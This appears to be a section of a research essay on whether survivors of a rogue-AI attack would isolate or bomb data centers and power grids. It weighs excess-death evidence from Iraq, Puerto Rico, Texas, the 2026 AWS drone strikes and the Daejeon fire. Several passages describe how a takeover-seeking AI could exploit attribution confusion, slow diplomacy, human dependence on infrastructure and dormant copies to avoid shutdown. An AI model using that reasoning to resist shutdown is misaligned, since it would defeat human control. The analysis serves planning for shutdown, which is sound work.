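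But uncertainty about who is responsible protects data centers much less from isolation than from destruction. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. Owners could reconnect any site that turned out to be clean, so a government that was only 50% sure of the culprit might be willing to disconnect a data center that it had good reason not to bomb.

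### Getting governments to act

Officials may also hesitate because they can't agree on whether they are in a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three RAND Europe exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. The officials played cabinet members in a country where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. They had no agreed thresholds for a national emergency, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

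After an attack that had killed millions, that debate would be short, but other difficulties in these exercises would last longer. The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. They also found it hard to act against a company that the state had publicly backed, because they would have to admit a failure and damage a strategic asset. This is a mild version of the dependence argument, since the government is slow to act even though it risks only political and economic harm. It is uncertain how far this applies in a war, when governments often accept losses that they would refuse in peacetime.

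Agreement between countries takes even longer, and in the European exercises international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. In every run of the Robot Insurgency exercise, once players knew about the rogue AI, they thought cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and they wanted a back channel to China set up in advance. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments might not be able to trust a call even if it went through.

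Players also worried that hostile states would take advantage of the chaos, and asked for ways to deter them. This makes cooperation harder, because a government that fears an invasion will not want to be the first to shut down its own networks. Vermeer thinks countries would do better to coordinate rapid local and national measures than to have one country act on the whole world. But that works only if they have planned it before the crisis.

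A post on an online forum, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, suggests a way to avoid the negotiations. The US government could hold a remote kill switch for China's leading AI laboratories, and China could hold one for America's, so that either government could act within minutes. But each would have to trust its rival not to use the switch in an ordinary trade dispute, and neither switch would shut down copies of the AI running elsewhere.

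These delays could look like restraint from outside, but they would be much less useful than actual restraint to an AI that needed time. Sable needs people to leave its data centers alone for about three years. Confusion over attribution and slow diplomacy might delay a strike for weeks, perhaps months, and after that the AI would need the survivors to choose not to strike. An AI that could finish its plans in a few days could rely on delay alone, whether or not people depended on the infrastructure.

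### Isolation compared with destruction

Cutting power to a few data centers sounds like the narrow tool that the players wanted. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, find that US officials could not do it both quickly and legally. They describe six steps for stopping an AI, each costlier or less precise than the ones before it:

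1. The developer or the company using the AI detects what it is doing.
2. They disconnect it from the network voluntarily or revoke its passwords and accounts.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The operator shuts down the data center.
5. The government forces network companies to disconnect it.
6. The government or a utility cuts it off from the electricity grid.

Colgan and colleagues accept that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency, though their paper focuses on a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that people can identify. Two of the other obstacles they describe are physical and would remain after a mass-casualty attack. Officials have to know where the AI is running, and on-site backup power can keep a data center going after it loses its grid connection, as happened in two recent events.

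Because data centers have backup power, blacking out a whole region to stop one of them is a bad idea. The homes, shops and water pumps around it would lose power at once, while the AI kept running on generators. If survivors controlled the area, they would do far less harm by sending people to shut the data center down. Cutting off a region makes more sense if they can't reach the site, or if they know the AI is somewhere in the region but not where.

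*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any method of shutdown works only if people identify the danger in time, can reach the systems involved, and don't create a greater hazard by interrupting them. The paper also distinguishes stopping one system from stopping the process it belongs to. Switching off an AI may come too late if other people and machines have already acted on its output.

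The harder problem with isolation is deciding when to end it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it, and warns that restoring the infrastructure before eliminating the AI would recreate the original problem. A contained AI might leave dormant copies on other devices and wait. Meanwhile, people without power would demand that it be restored.

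In the first section's example, isolation left 76 million expected survivors, compared with 70 million if nobody acted, but only because engineers soon restored the services people needed most. Suppose instead that the engineers had to check every machine before reconnecting anything, and that 15 million of the 100 million survivors died in the meantime. With the danger still at 20%, the expected number would fall to 80% of 85 million, or 68 million, which is fewer than if nobody acted.

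Destroying the sites would not remove any dormant copies of the AI elsewhere, and the damage would take much longer to reverse than isolation would. Isolation therefore looks like the better first move in most cases. Destruction makes more sense when survivors expect to lose control of a site or cannot keep it switched off.

### Preparing for a shutdown

Gruetzemacher proposes matching the response to the danger. Against an AI that is deliberately undermining human control, governments would begin by monitoring it more closely and isolating particular systems. In a more serious case, they would shut down networks and deny it computing power. In the most serious case, they would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent extinction.

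He argues that officials are more likely to authorize such steps if they know the harm will be manageable, so he recommends preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power in advance. He expects these preparations to have some deterrent effect as well, because an AI planning a takeover would be less sure of succeeding. He accepts the premise of the dependence argument and uses it as a reason to make people less dependent. His argument is plausible, and the backup systems that RAND's players asked for fit it well, but nobody has tested it on officials facing a real shutdown. The deterrent would also work only if the AI knew about the preparations and believed that officials would act on them.

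Some planning was under way by October 2026, but little of it was of this kind. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, an article for the news site Axios, Curi (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely such event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Their planning focuses on the public and political backlash, and mainly on educating members of Congress. A required kill switch for advanced AI has support from both parties and from some in the industry, but experts question whether anyone could turn off all AI systems.

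Colgan and colleagues find a similar gap in proposals in Washington, which focus on who should decide to stop an AI and give too little detail on how to carry out the decision. The players in RAND's exercise had the authority to recommend almost anything to the president, but they lacked a way to switch off the dangerous systems without switching off everything else.

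## What losing an electricity grid costs

Nobody could tell the players in RAND's exercise how much secondary harm their emergency measures would do. There is some evidence for electricity, because wars, storms and equipment failures have cut off power to whole cities and countries. Iraq comes closest to what survivors would face. A US-led coalition destroyed most of Iraq's power system in 1991, and another US-led force invaded in 2003 but spared most of it.

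### Iraq in 1991

The United Nations imposed sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the coalition began 43 days of bombing the following January. Gellman (1991) reported in *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* that the target list included 28 important electricity-generating sites. Aircraft flew 215 missions against them, and within a week Iraq had shut down what remained of its national grid. A Harvard team later visited most of the country's 20 generating plants and reported that bombing had damaged or destroyed 17 of them, 11 beyond repair.

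Planners told Gellman they chose electricity because modern armies depend on it and nobody can stockpile it. They also wanted leverage after the war. Colonel John Warden, an Air Force strategist, said that Saddam Hussein could not restore the power without foreign help, which the coalition could then offer in return for concessions. So the coalition attacked the grid partly because Iraqis depended on it. The planners did not depend on it themselves. The 1991 attack is therefore good evidence of the harm a strike causes, but not of whether people would attack their own grid.

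After the war, Iraq could generate less than 300 megawatts, about 4% of its earlier capacity, according to *War, Sanctions, and Humanitarian Assistance* (Zaidi, 1994). Without power, pumps and treatment plants stopped, sewage backed up into the streets, and germs got into the drinking water. Blood supplies, vaccines and medicines spoiled without refrigeration, and hospitals rationed incubators and surgery based on when they had power. Most major hospitals dropped to 40–50% of their original capacity while more people were falling ill from the water.

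The country's leaders suffered much less. Thomas Griffith, a US airman whom Iraq held prisoner in Baghdad during the bombing, wrote a history of such attacks, *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). Most of the places his captors took him had no electricity, but he remembers lights, heating and a working kitchen in the military intelligence bunker, and riding an elevator down to his cell in another intelligence building. His history describes the same pattern in North Vietnam, where American bombing eliminated about 85% of generating capacity in 1967 and the government used some 2,000 portable generators to supply its most important users. This supports the earlier suggestion that leaders with generators might be more willing than the public to give up the grid.

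Repairs went faster than one might expect. US analysts had estimated that a bombed transformer yard would take about a year to repair with Western help, and a main generator hall five years. But by late August 1991, Iraqi engineers had restored enough generation to meet 68% of the previous year's peak demand, according to the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). This was only 37% of the capacity installed before the bombing, because the old system had a lot to spare. The engineers improvised and took parts from wrecked equipment, but by then they had used up those parts. Iraq could not make replacements, many of which were specific to the companies in Europe, Japan and North America that had built the plants.

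### How many Iraqi children died

The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from a survey of families that the same team carried out in August and September 1991. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine. The team chose 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households to represent the whole country. Interviewers independent of the Iraqi authorities asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the birth and death dates of all her children born since the start of 1985. The survey recorded 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died.

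The study found that, after adjusting for age, children under five died at 3.2 times the prewar rate once the war began (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). It estimated that between January and August 1991 there were over 46,900 more deaths than would have been expected without the crisis.

The survey could not separate the loss of electricity from other causes. Within a year, Iraqis had been through bombing, sanctions, and uprisings that the government put down by force. Zaidi, who took part in the fieldwork, wrote that by August 1991 these were impossible to disentangle. Deaths from diarrhea rose more than fivefold, as one would expect when water and sewage systems fail. But the International Study Team's engineers thought that a shortage of spare parts and chlorine was impairing water treatment more than war damage was, though the lack of power also limited it substantially.

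The regional figures also suggest that the blackout was only part of the cause. The whole country lost its grid, but child mortality rose 5.3-fold in the north and 3.4-fold in the south, the two regions where the uprisings took place, and 1.7-fold in Baghdad. Baghdad's water supply also recovered sooner, so the fighting doesn't explain the whole difference.

Survivors of an AI attack who lost their grid would probably lose foreign trade and public order around the same time. The combined death toll from these causes in Iraq may therefore be a better guide to what they would face than the number of deaths from the blackout alone.

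Human Rights Watch put Iraq's population at almost 18.8 million in mid-1990, so the 46,900 deaths, which exclude everyone over five, would be about 0.25% of the population. Griffith cites one estimate of 70,000 deaths at all ages from the lack of electricity (0.37%) and another of 100,000 deaths from disease after the war (0.53%). In May 1991, the Harvard team had projected that at least 170,000 young children would die over the following year (0.9%).

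Estimates of deaths among young children for the rest of the decade vary much more. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one of 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998, and another of no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the Iraqi government had rigged a 1999 survey behind the most widely quoted high figures, and that later surveys showed no major rise in child mortality after 1990. If they are right, the increase in 1991 was either brief or smaller than it first looked.

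### Why the coalition spared the grid in 2003

Before the 2003 invasion, activists moved into a Baghdad power station as human shields. In *Iraq*, an article for a Chatham House magazine, Knights (2003) pointed out that this was unnecessary because American planners had long ago removed that station and most others like it from their target lists.

The planners of the 2003 invasion had humanitarian and legal reasons to spare Iraq's electricity grid, but they also expected to be responsible for the country afterward. A prewar analysis from the Washington Institute describes a US government plan to keep water, sanitation and electricity working in the cities and to rebuild the country's infrastructure within 18 months. Any strike on infrastructure that civilians also used needed special authorization. The 1991 coalition had no plan to govern Iraq, and it bombed generating plants partly because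 they would be hard to repair. The difference is some evidence for the dependence argument, because the attackers held back when they expected to need the target themselves. The evidence is limited, though, because they were confident of winning and the enemy did not threaten their survival.

A senior US officer told Human Rights Watch that during the 2003 air war in Iraq, American forces attacked equipment that distributes electricity but no generating plants (*Off Target*, 2003). Most of these attacks used carbon-fiber filaments, which short-circuit equipment and are supposed to disable it only temporarily. At al-Nasiriyya, in southern Iraq, the short circuit started a fire that destroyed three transformers. The next day an aircraft strafed the station that was still supplying the city, and the power stayed off for 30 days.

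The director of the city's main hospital said nobody died as a direct result, but the generators were at their limit and the city had a water crisis. People dug up pipes outside their homes to look for water, and often found it contaminated. Human Rights Watch could not establish what military purpose the attacks had served. Survivors who control their own grid can shut it down by opening a switch instead of dropping filaments on it, but anyone trying to temporarily disable somebody else's grid should expect some accidents like this one.

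American forces were less restrained about telephones. They waited before attacking the civilian network, but then destroyed much of it, including the exchanges that carried all international calls, because the Iraqi military relied on it too. The prospect of running the country afterward did not stop them from attacking a service that was helping the enemy fight. An AI's data centers would be more like the telephone exchanges than the power stations.

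On April 3, 2003, most of Baghdad lost power. American officials had been citing the city's lights as proof that they were sparing civilians. PBS (2003) reported that General Richard Myers, the most senior US military officer, denied within minutes that US aircraft had hit the power supply. A government bulletin the next day, *Fear and Terror Are Beginning to Evaporate in Iraq, Pentagon Says* (2003), included another denial.

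Whatever caused that blackout, sparing the grid did not keep it running. According to MERIP's *Rewiring a State* (2013), Iraq generated 4,000 megawatts before the occupation and 711 within a month of the invasion. Bombing and combat had damaged nearly 50 transmission towers. By mid-June, looters had destroyed 700 for their metal. In Electricity Forum's *Baghdad Power-Water Still Below Prewar Levels*, the US general overseeing repairs also blamed looting, sabotage and decades of neglect, and called the combat damage comparatively light.

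The break-even rule counts against a strike only the deaths that would not have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of survivors would die if they bombed their grid, but 6% would die even if they spared it, because looting and a shortage of engineers would shut much of it down. The strike would then kill an additional 4% of survivors.

### Blackouts that last hours or days

When a grid loses power without much physical damage, operators can usually restart it quickly. On April 28, 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity shortly after midday. By about four the next morning, operators had the high-voltage network running again in both countries. Hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power re-energized parts of the grid, and France and Morocco supplied electricity across the border. News reports linked a handful of deaths to the blackout,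 including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes.

This is encouraging for isolation, because the loss of life might be small if survivors could cut power to a region and restore it a day or two later. But the restart relied on trained staff, working communications and neighbors with power to spare, and survivors of a mass-casualty attack might have none of these.

Even a short blackout kills more people than are first counted. New York lost power for up to about 29 hours in August 2003. In *Lights Out*, published in 2012, Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared deaths in the city on those days with the number expected from the season, the weather and longer trends. They found about 90 more deaths than expected, an increase of 28%. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the additional deaths were from disease, and nobody would have linked many of them to the blackout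 without this comparison.

In Texas in February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants and the gas supply that fed them, and more than four million homes and businesses lost electricity, some for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths, most from the cold. A BuzzFeed News analysis estimated about 700 deaths above the usual number, with a range of 426 to 978. Neither figure separates deaths caused by the outages from deaths the cold would have caused anyway. The state's grid operator later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a complete collapse, which could have left Texas without normal power for weeks or longer.

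### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria knocked out Puerto Rico's whole grid in September 2017, and crews needed almost a year to reconnect the last homes. The official death toll stood at 64 for months. The governor then commissioned an independent study from George Washington University, which published *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* in August 2018.

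The researchers used monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for age, sex, season and how poor each municipality was. They subtracted this prediction from the deaths officially recorded between September 2017 and February 2018. They also adjusted for the departure of about 280,000 residents, or 8% of the population, by February. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so ignoring the departures would have hidden some of the excess. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths (95% confidence interval 2,658 to 3,290).

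*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, an earlier study led by Harvard researchers and published in May 2018, reached a higher but much less certain figure. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households, asked who had died, and applied the death rate to the whole island. They estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017, with a 95% confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. The interval is wide because the estimate rests on only 38 deaths in the surveyed households after the storm. But the survey gives a better idea of what people went through. The average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without water, and respondents blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

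Both numbers include deaths from the hurricane's other effects, such as destroyed homes and blocked roads, as well as from lost electricity. Lynn Goldman, who helped write the George Washington study, told Good Morning America that people had problems with electricity, food, water and health care for months. George Washington University's *Poor and Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced a Persistent Risk of Dying* (2018) reports that the danger lasted longest in the poorest municipalities, where the risk of death was 45% higher than expected and had not returned to normal when the study period ended.

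### Comparing the tolls with the break-even share

The 2,975 deaths were 0.09% of Puerto Rico's population of about 3.3 million. The other estimates give these shares:

| Event | Estimated excess deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, January–August 1991 (Ascherio and colleagues) | 46,900 children under five | 0.25% |
| Puerto Rico, September–December 2017 (Kishore and colleagues) | 4,645 | 0.14% |
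| Puerto Rico, September 2017–February 2018 (George Washington University) | 2,975 | 0.09% |
| Texas, February 2021 (BuzzFeed News) | about 700 | 0.002% |
| New York, August 2003 (Anderson and Bell) | about 90 | 0.001% |

The lowest break-even share in the first section's examples, for a strike that barely worked, was 6.7%, about 75 times Puerto Rico's share and 27 times Iraq's. Among 100 million survivors, Puerto Rico's share would mean about 90,000 deaths.

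Even a strike that barely reduced the risk could be worth the loss of 0.09% of the survivors. If it reduced the AI's chance of killing everyone from 30% to 29.9%, the break-even share would be about 0.14%, so it would still save lives on balance. If a strike killed no larger a share of people than these disasters did, the dependence argument would fail in almost any case where the AI was a serious threat. A defender of the argument has to show that losing a grid after a catastrophe would be many times deadlier than it was in these disasters.

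### When a whole country loses power for months

A hospital with a generator can manage for a few days without grid power, and most towns have some treated water and food in storage. Over months, hospitals and towns depend on the industries that resupply them, which also need electricity.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances and then enter homes safely, are the slowest part of a grid to replace. Large ones weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported waiting times of 80 to 210 weeks, even with factories running normally. If many countries lost transformers at once, the factories might have no power, and their suppliers might be unable to ship steel and copper.

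Fuel runs short much sooner. Refineries, pipelines and most filling stations need electricity to pump it, and backup generators need regular fuel deliveries. A power cut at a refinery hundreds of miles away could therefore stop a hospital's generator. Water treatment has a similar problem because it uses chlorine, which manufacturers make by passing an electric current through salt water. Iraq's treatment plants were short of chlorine even though factories abroad were still producing it.

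Food shortages would take longer to develop but could cause far more deaths. *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) estimated that factory-made nitrogen fertilizer was feeding almost half the world's people. Farms also need diesel for their machinery and, in dry places, electricity for irrigation. Zaidi reports that the International Study Team found Iraqi farm output down by 75–80% in 1991, partly because of the power failures and partly because sanctions kept out fertilizer, seeds and equipment. Iraq had grown only 30% of its food before the crisis, and government rations covered at most half of what people needed.

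In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how far crop yields would fall worldwide without industry. They used a statistical model of how yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat vary with inputs such as fertilizer, pesticides and machinery. In the first year, when farmers could ration existing stocks, predicted yields fell by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. After the stocks ran out, predicted yields were 35% to 48% below current levels. Losses reached 75% in some parts of Europe and the Americas but were much smaller in most African countries, where farmers use fewer of these inputs.

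A 48% fall in crops would not necessarily starve 48% of the population. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in *Redefining agricultural yields* (2013) that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, and that most of the rest goes to animals and biofuel. If survivors ate those crops themselves, the remaining 52% of the harvest would almost match what people now eat directly, though they would lose most of their meat and milk. They would also have to move the grain from farms to cities, and without fuel or working payments, that might be harder than growing it.

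### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The most alarming estimate of a long national blackout is that it would kill up to 90% of Americans within a year. It comes from a July 2008 congressional hearing, where Representative Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which a HEMP attack destroys the US grid and 90% of the population is dead a year later. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired a commission that Congress had set up to study such attacks, replied that it was in the right range. He reasoned that the country might support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy.

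The 90% figure was one expert's judgment about the plot of a novel. It came to sound like one of the commission's findings after Peter Vincent Pry, who had worked for the commission, repeated it to Congress in later years. It doesn't fit history especially well, because the United States had about 76 million people in 1900, when hardly any farms had electricity, though they did have draft animals and people who knew how to work them. The crop model does not support a 90% death toll by itself, since yields fall by roughly half at worst on average. Reaching that toll requires assuming that transport and public order collapse as well.

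Other critics doubt that the blackout would be that large. The Electric Power Research Institute, which US utilities fund, concluded in 2019 after three years of research that a high-altitude burst could black out a region of several states, but probably not the whole country, and that it would damage few large transformers. This challenges Graham's premise that the whole grid would stay down for a year, but doesn't show how many people would die if it did.

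Whether survivors should bomb a grid depends heavily on which estimate is right. A toll of 90% is a thousand times the share of people who died in Puerto Rico. Suppose a strike would kill 90% of survivors and leave the AI with a 10% chance of killing the rest. The strike would save more lives on average only if the AI had more than a 91% chance of killing everyone without it. Officials who believed the 90% figure would almost never bomb a national grid, while those who expected a toll like Puerto Rico's would hardly hesitate. To predict what officials would do, an AI would need to know which estimate they believed, as well as which was true.

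### Help from outside

All the measured tolls come from places that the rest of the world could help. After Maria, the mainland United States sent food, fuel, generators and repair crews, and many of the people most at risk could leave by plane. Even Iraq, under sanctions, got medicines from the World Health Organization and UNICEF. Neighboring countries sent electricity to Spain and Portugal.

Without that help, more of the sick would stay where they were, and engineers would run out of spare parts as they did in Iraq. Deaths would also rise faster than the number of people without power. If one hospital in a hundred fails, ambulances can take its patients to the others, but if they all fail, the patients have nowhere to go. Multiplying Puerto Rico's 0.09% by the population of a continent would therefore far underestimate the deaths.

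How much too low these figures are would depend on what the first attack had left. In the Sable story, nine-tenths of humanity is still alive after six months and the factories are working, so a country that bombed its own grid could hope to buy transformers from one that hadn't. After an attack that killed most people everywhere, the specialists who build transformers might be dead, and neighboring countries would need their own spare parts. But with fewer people left, the survivors might have more stored food per person and need less electricity. Neither Iraq nor Puerto Rico lost enough of its people to show how much that would help.

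## Data centers lost in the Gulf and in South Korea

The blackouts in Iraq and Puerto Rico stopped almost everything that runs on electricity. Survivors who struck only an AI's data centers would lose just the other services those data centers provided. Two recent events show what people lose when a data center fails. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. In September 2025, a fire shut down a data center that housed about 40% of the South Korean government's computer systems.

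### The drone strikes of March 1, 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents cloud computing and storage to other organizations. It groups its data centers into regions and splits each region into availability zones, which have separate buildings, power, cooling and networks so that one can fail without stopping the others. The UAE region has three zones.

Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the UAE on Sunday, March 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The strikes were retaliation for American and Israeli attacks on Iran, and they knocked two of the three zones there offline. Another drone exploded near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, and one zone there lost power. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

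AWS at first reported only that "objects" had struck one site at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time (mid-afternoon in the UAE) and started a fire, without mentioning drones, according to its status page as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The fire department then cut the power to the building and its generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Colgan and colleagues consider backup generators one of the obstacles to shutting down an AI from a distance, but here firefighters at the site were able to shut them off.

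The outage spread to companies that relied on AWS. Tom's Hardware lists the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three of the largest banks in the UAE. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon* adds the delivery company Talabat and the trading app Sarwa.

Most of these companies recovered within three days. Careem was back on Tuesday, March 3, after moving its operations overnight to AWS regions elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and call center were down for 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines and online banking site kept working, according to Khan (2026), in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*. The bank did not say what caused the problem. Emirates NBD had delays in phone and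 WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent trouble with internet and mobile banking. By Thursday, the central bank's governor was saying banks were operating normally, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says*.

Banks in the UAE could not simply follow Careem abroad, because the country has strict rules about keeping customer data within its borders. Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) reported on March 10 that the central bank had given them short-term permission to move some of it. Colgan and colleagues expect something similar in a much larger emergency, when officials may quickly set legal obstacles aside.

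Data that customers had not copied elsewhere was harder to replace. EnterpriseAM, which lost its website, filled the gaps by hand from files on its office computers. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that in April a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region there went offline, although most customers had already left. Those who had stayed could no longer move their work or back it up, according to *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a customer notice from the database company MongoDB.

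On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) adds that AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, one of which had survived the first day.

The buildings were out of use for months, but most of the services came back within days because AWS had working data centers in Europe, Asia and the United States. After a worldwide attack, those data centers might be damaged, full or unreachable. An AI running on rented machines could also move to another country, as Careem did, if it found enough suitable chips free there. Bombing its old site would then achieve little.

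### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain facility to find out what part such centers play in the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The US military uses AWS, including to run an AI model for some intelligence work, but nobody outside has established whether the strikes affected this use. A US Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the military keeps its sensitive work in facilities on American soil.

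The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf states, weaken or learn about its enemies' military computing, and disrupt ordinary life. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites.

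Iran's Revolutionary Guard later gave revenge as a reason too. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Guard claimed to have destroyed an Amazon site in retaliation for assassinations. On July 21, the Guard claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Bahraini, US and Amazon officials had not responded when Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared. If that attack happened, it hit a cloud region that had been offline since April.

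Iran's strikes show that a government may attack a data center without knowing what runs inside it, and that air defenses may not stop the attack. But none of this shows that people would attack data centers they need. Iran's banks and hospitals did not run on AWS, so Iran lost nothing when the buildings burned. The coalition that bombed Iraq's power plants in 1991 didn't depend on its targets either.

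They are also a real example of how the government most willing to strike may depend little on the targets, a possibility raised in the first section. An AI could correctly predict that the UAE would never bomb its own data centers and still lose them to an Iranian strike.

### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a lithium battery exploded while workers were replacing part of the backup power supply at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours. The building housed 647 government systems, according to Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway*. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution. Officials later raised the number of affected systems to 709.

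Some services kept running from the government's two other sites, in Daegu and Gwangju. But the government had no duplicate of the Daejeon site that could take over at once, as BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* explains.

The worst loss was G-Drive, where officials stored their working documents. It held 858 terabytes, and a source at the interior ministry said it was too large to back up. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* puts the number of users at 125,000, while other reports give about 191,000.

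The same ministry source said the other 95 destroyed systems had backup copies of their data. But Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites figures from a lawmaker's office showing that none of the 96 had spare servers ready to take over. Engineers therefore had to rebuild the machines before they could use the copies.

The fire stopped the national computer system that South Korean doctors normally use to report infectious diseases. While it was down, the country's disease control agency took reports of the most dangerous diseases by telephone. For less urgent ones, it had an online form ready within 24 hours, which local health centers filled in with cases that clinics phoned or faxed to them.

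When the old system came back on October 28, the agency compared its records for 21 diseases with those from the makeshift form. The form contained 3,913 cases and the restored system 4,098, so the form had recorded about 95% of them. Some of the missing cases were probably ones that laboratories confirmed later.

That is impressive for a substitute that took a day to build. But the forms ran on Naver's and Google's commercial cloud services, so the agency had mostly replaced the lost data center with other data centers. If those had failed too, it would have had only telephones and fax machines.

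Recovery was slow. Three days after the fire, the government expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 damaged systems (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). By October 11, 238 of the 709 systems were working (Asia Business Daily, *238 Systems Restored After NIRA Fire*), and by October 23 about 450 were (w.media, 2025, *South Korea DC fire*).

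These numbers suggest that isolation may be harder to reverse than it is supposed to be. If the fire destroyed 96 of the 709 systems, 613 escaped direct damage. At least 375 of those 613 were still off after 15 days, because only 238 systems of any kind were working. A planned shutdown with no smoke or burnt wiring would surely be quicker to undo. But the engineers in the first section's example, who restore the most important services soon after isolating a site, might need longer than one would hope.

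The fire also gives a little evidence about whether people would be willing to shut down systems they need. Staff in Daejeon switched off 551 systems that the public relied on, and firefighters in the UAE cut the power to a data center that other businesses used. Both groups were preventing something worse and expected the machines to be turned back on. But they weren't weighing deaths from lost services, so these cases are better evidence that people would isolate a site for safety than that they would destroy one.

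### Which services need AI models

Databases record bank balances, patients' allergies and the contents of shipping containers. Ordinary programs look up and change these records according to fixed rules, and any general-purpose server can run those programs. An advanced language model instead combines its input with billions of stored numbers for every word it produces, so serving many users takes large numbers of GPUs or similar chips.

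Many AI models are much smaller than the most advanced ones. A model that flags a suspicious card payment or marks a shadow on an X-ray may run on one server, or inside the scanner. A hospital can therefore use AI every day without depending on the data centers that run the most advanced models.

The AWS services that failed in the Gulf were mainly storage, databases and general-purpose computing. The systems that stopped in Daejeon included the government's main web portal and tax services. Both outages would have been about as bad if large language models did not exist.

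In July 2026, 22% of businesses surveyed by the US Census Bureau said they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A business can use AI without depending on it. For example, a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot can go back to writing them by hand. The figure also leaves out firms that rely on AI only indirectly, such as one whose supplier uses it to schedule deliveries.

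Banks are spending heavily on AI. The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI* (2026) reports that Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank topped an index of responsible AI use. Both were among the banks that had outages in March, when their customers lost access to their accounts.

Hospitals use AI more widely than most businesses. In a 2024 survey for the US health department, 71% of nonfederal acute-care hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their patient record systems. This AI estimates, for example, which patients are likely to get worse. Losing it would lead to some deaths, but nurses and doctors could still check on patients.

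Losing ordinary software can do more damage. Change Healthcare mostly handled bills, insurance claims and approvals, but after a cyberattack on the company in February 2024, 74% of hospitals answering an American Hospital Association survey reported a direct effect on patient care.

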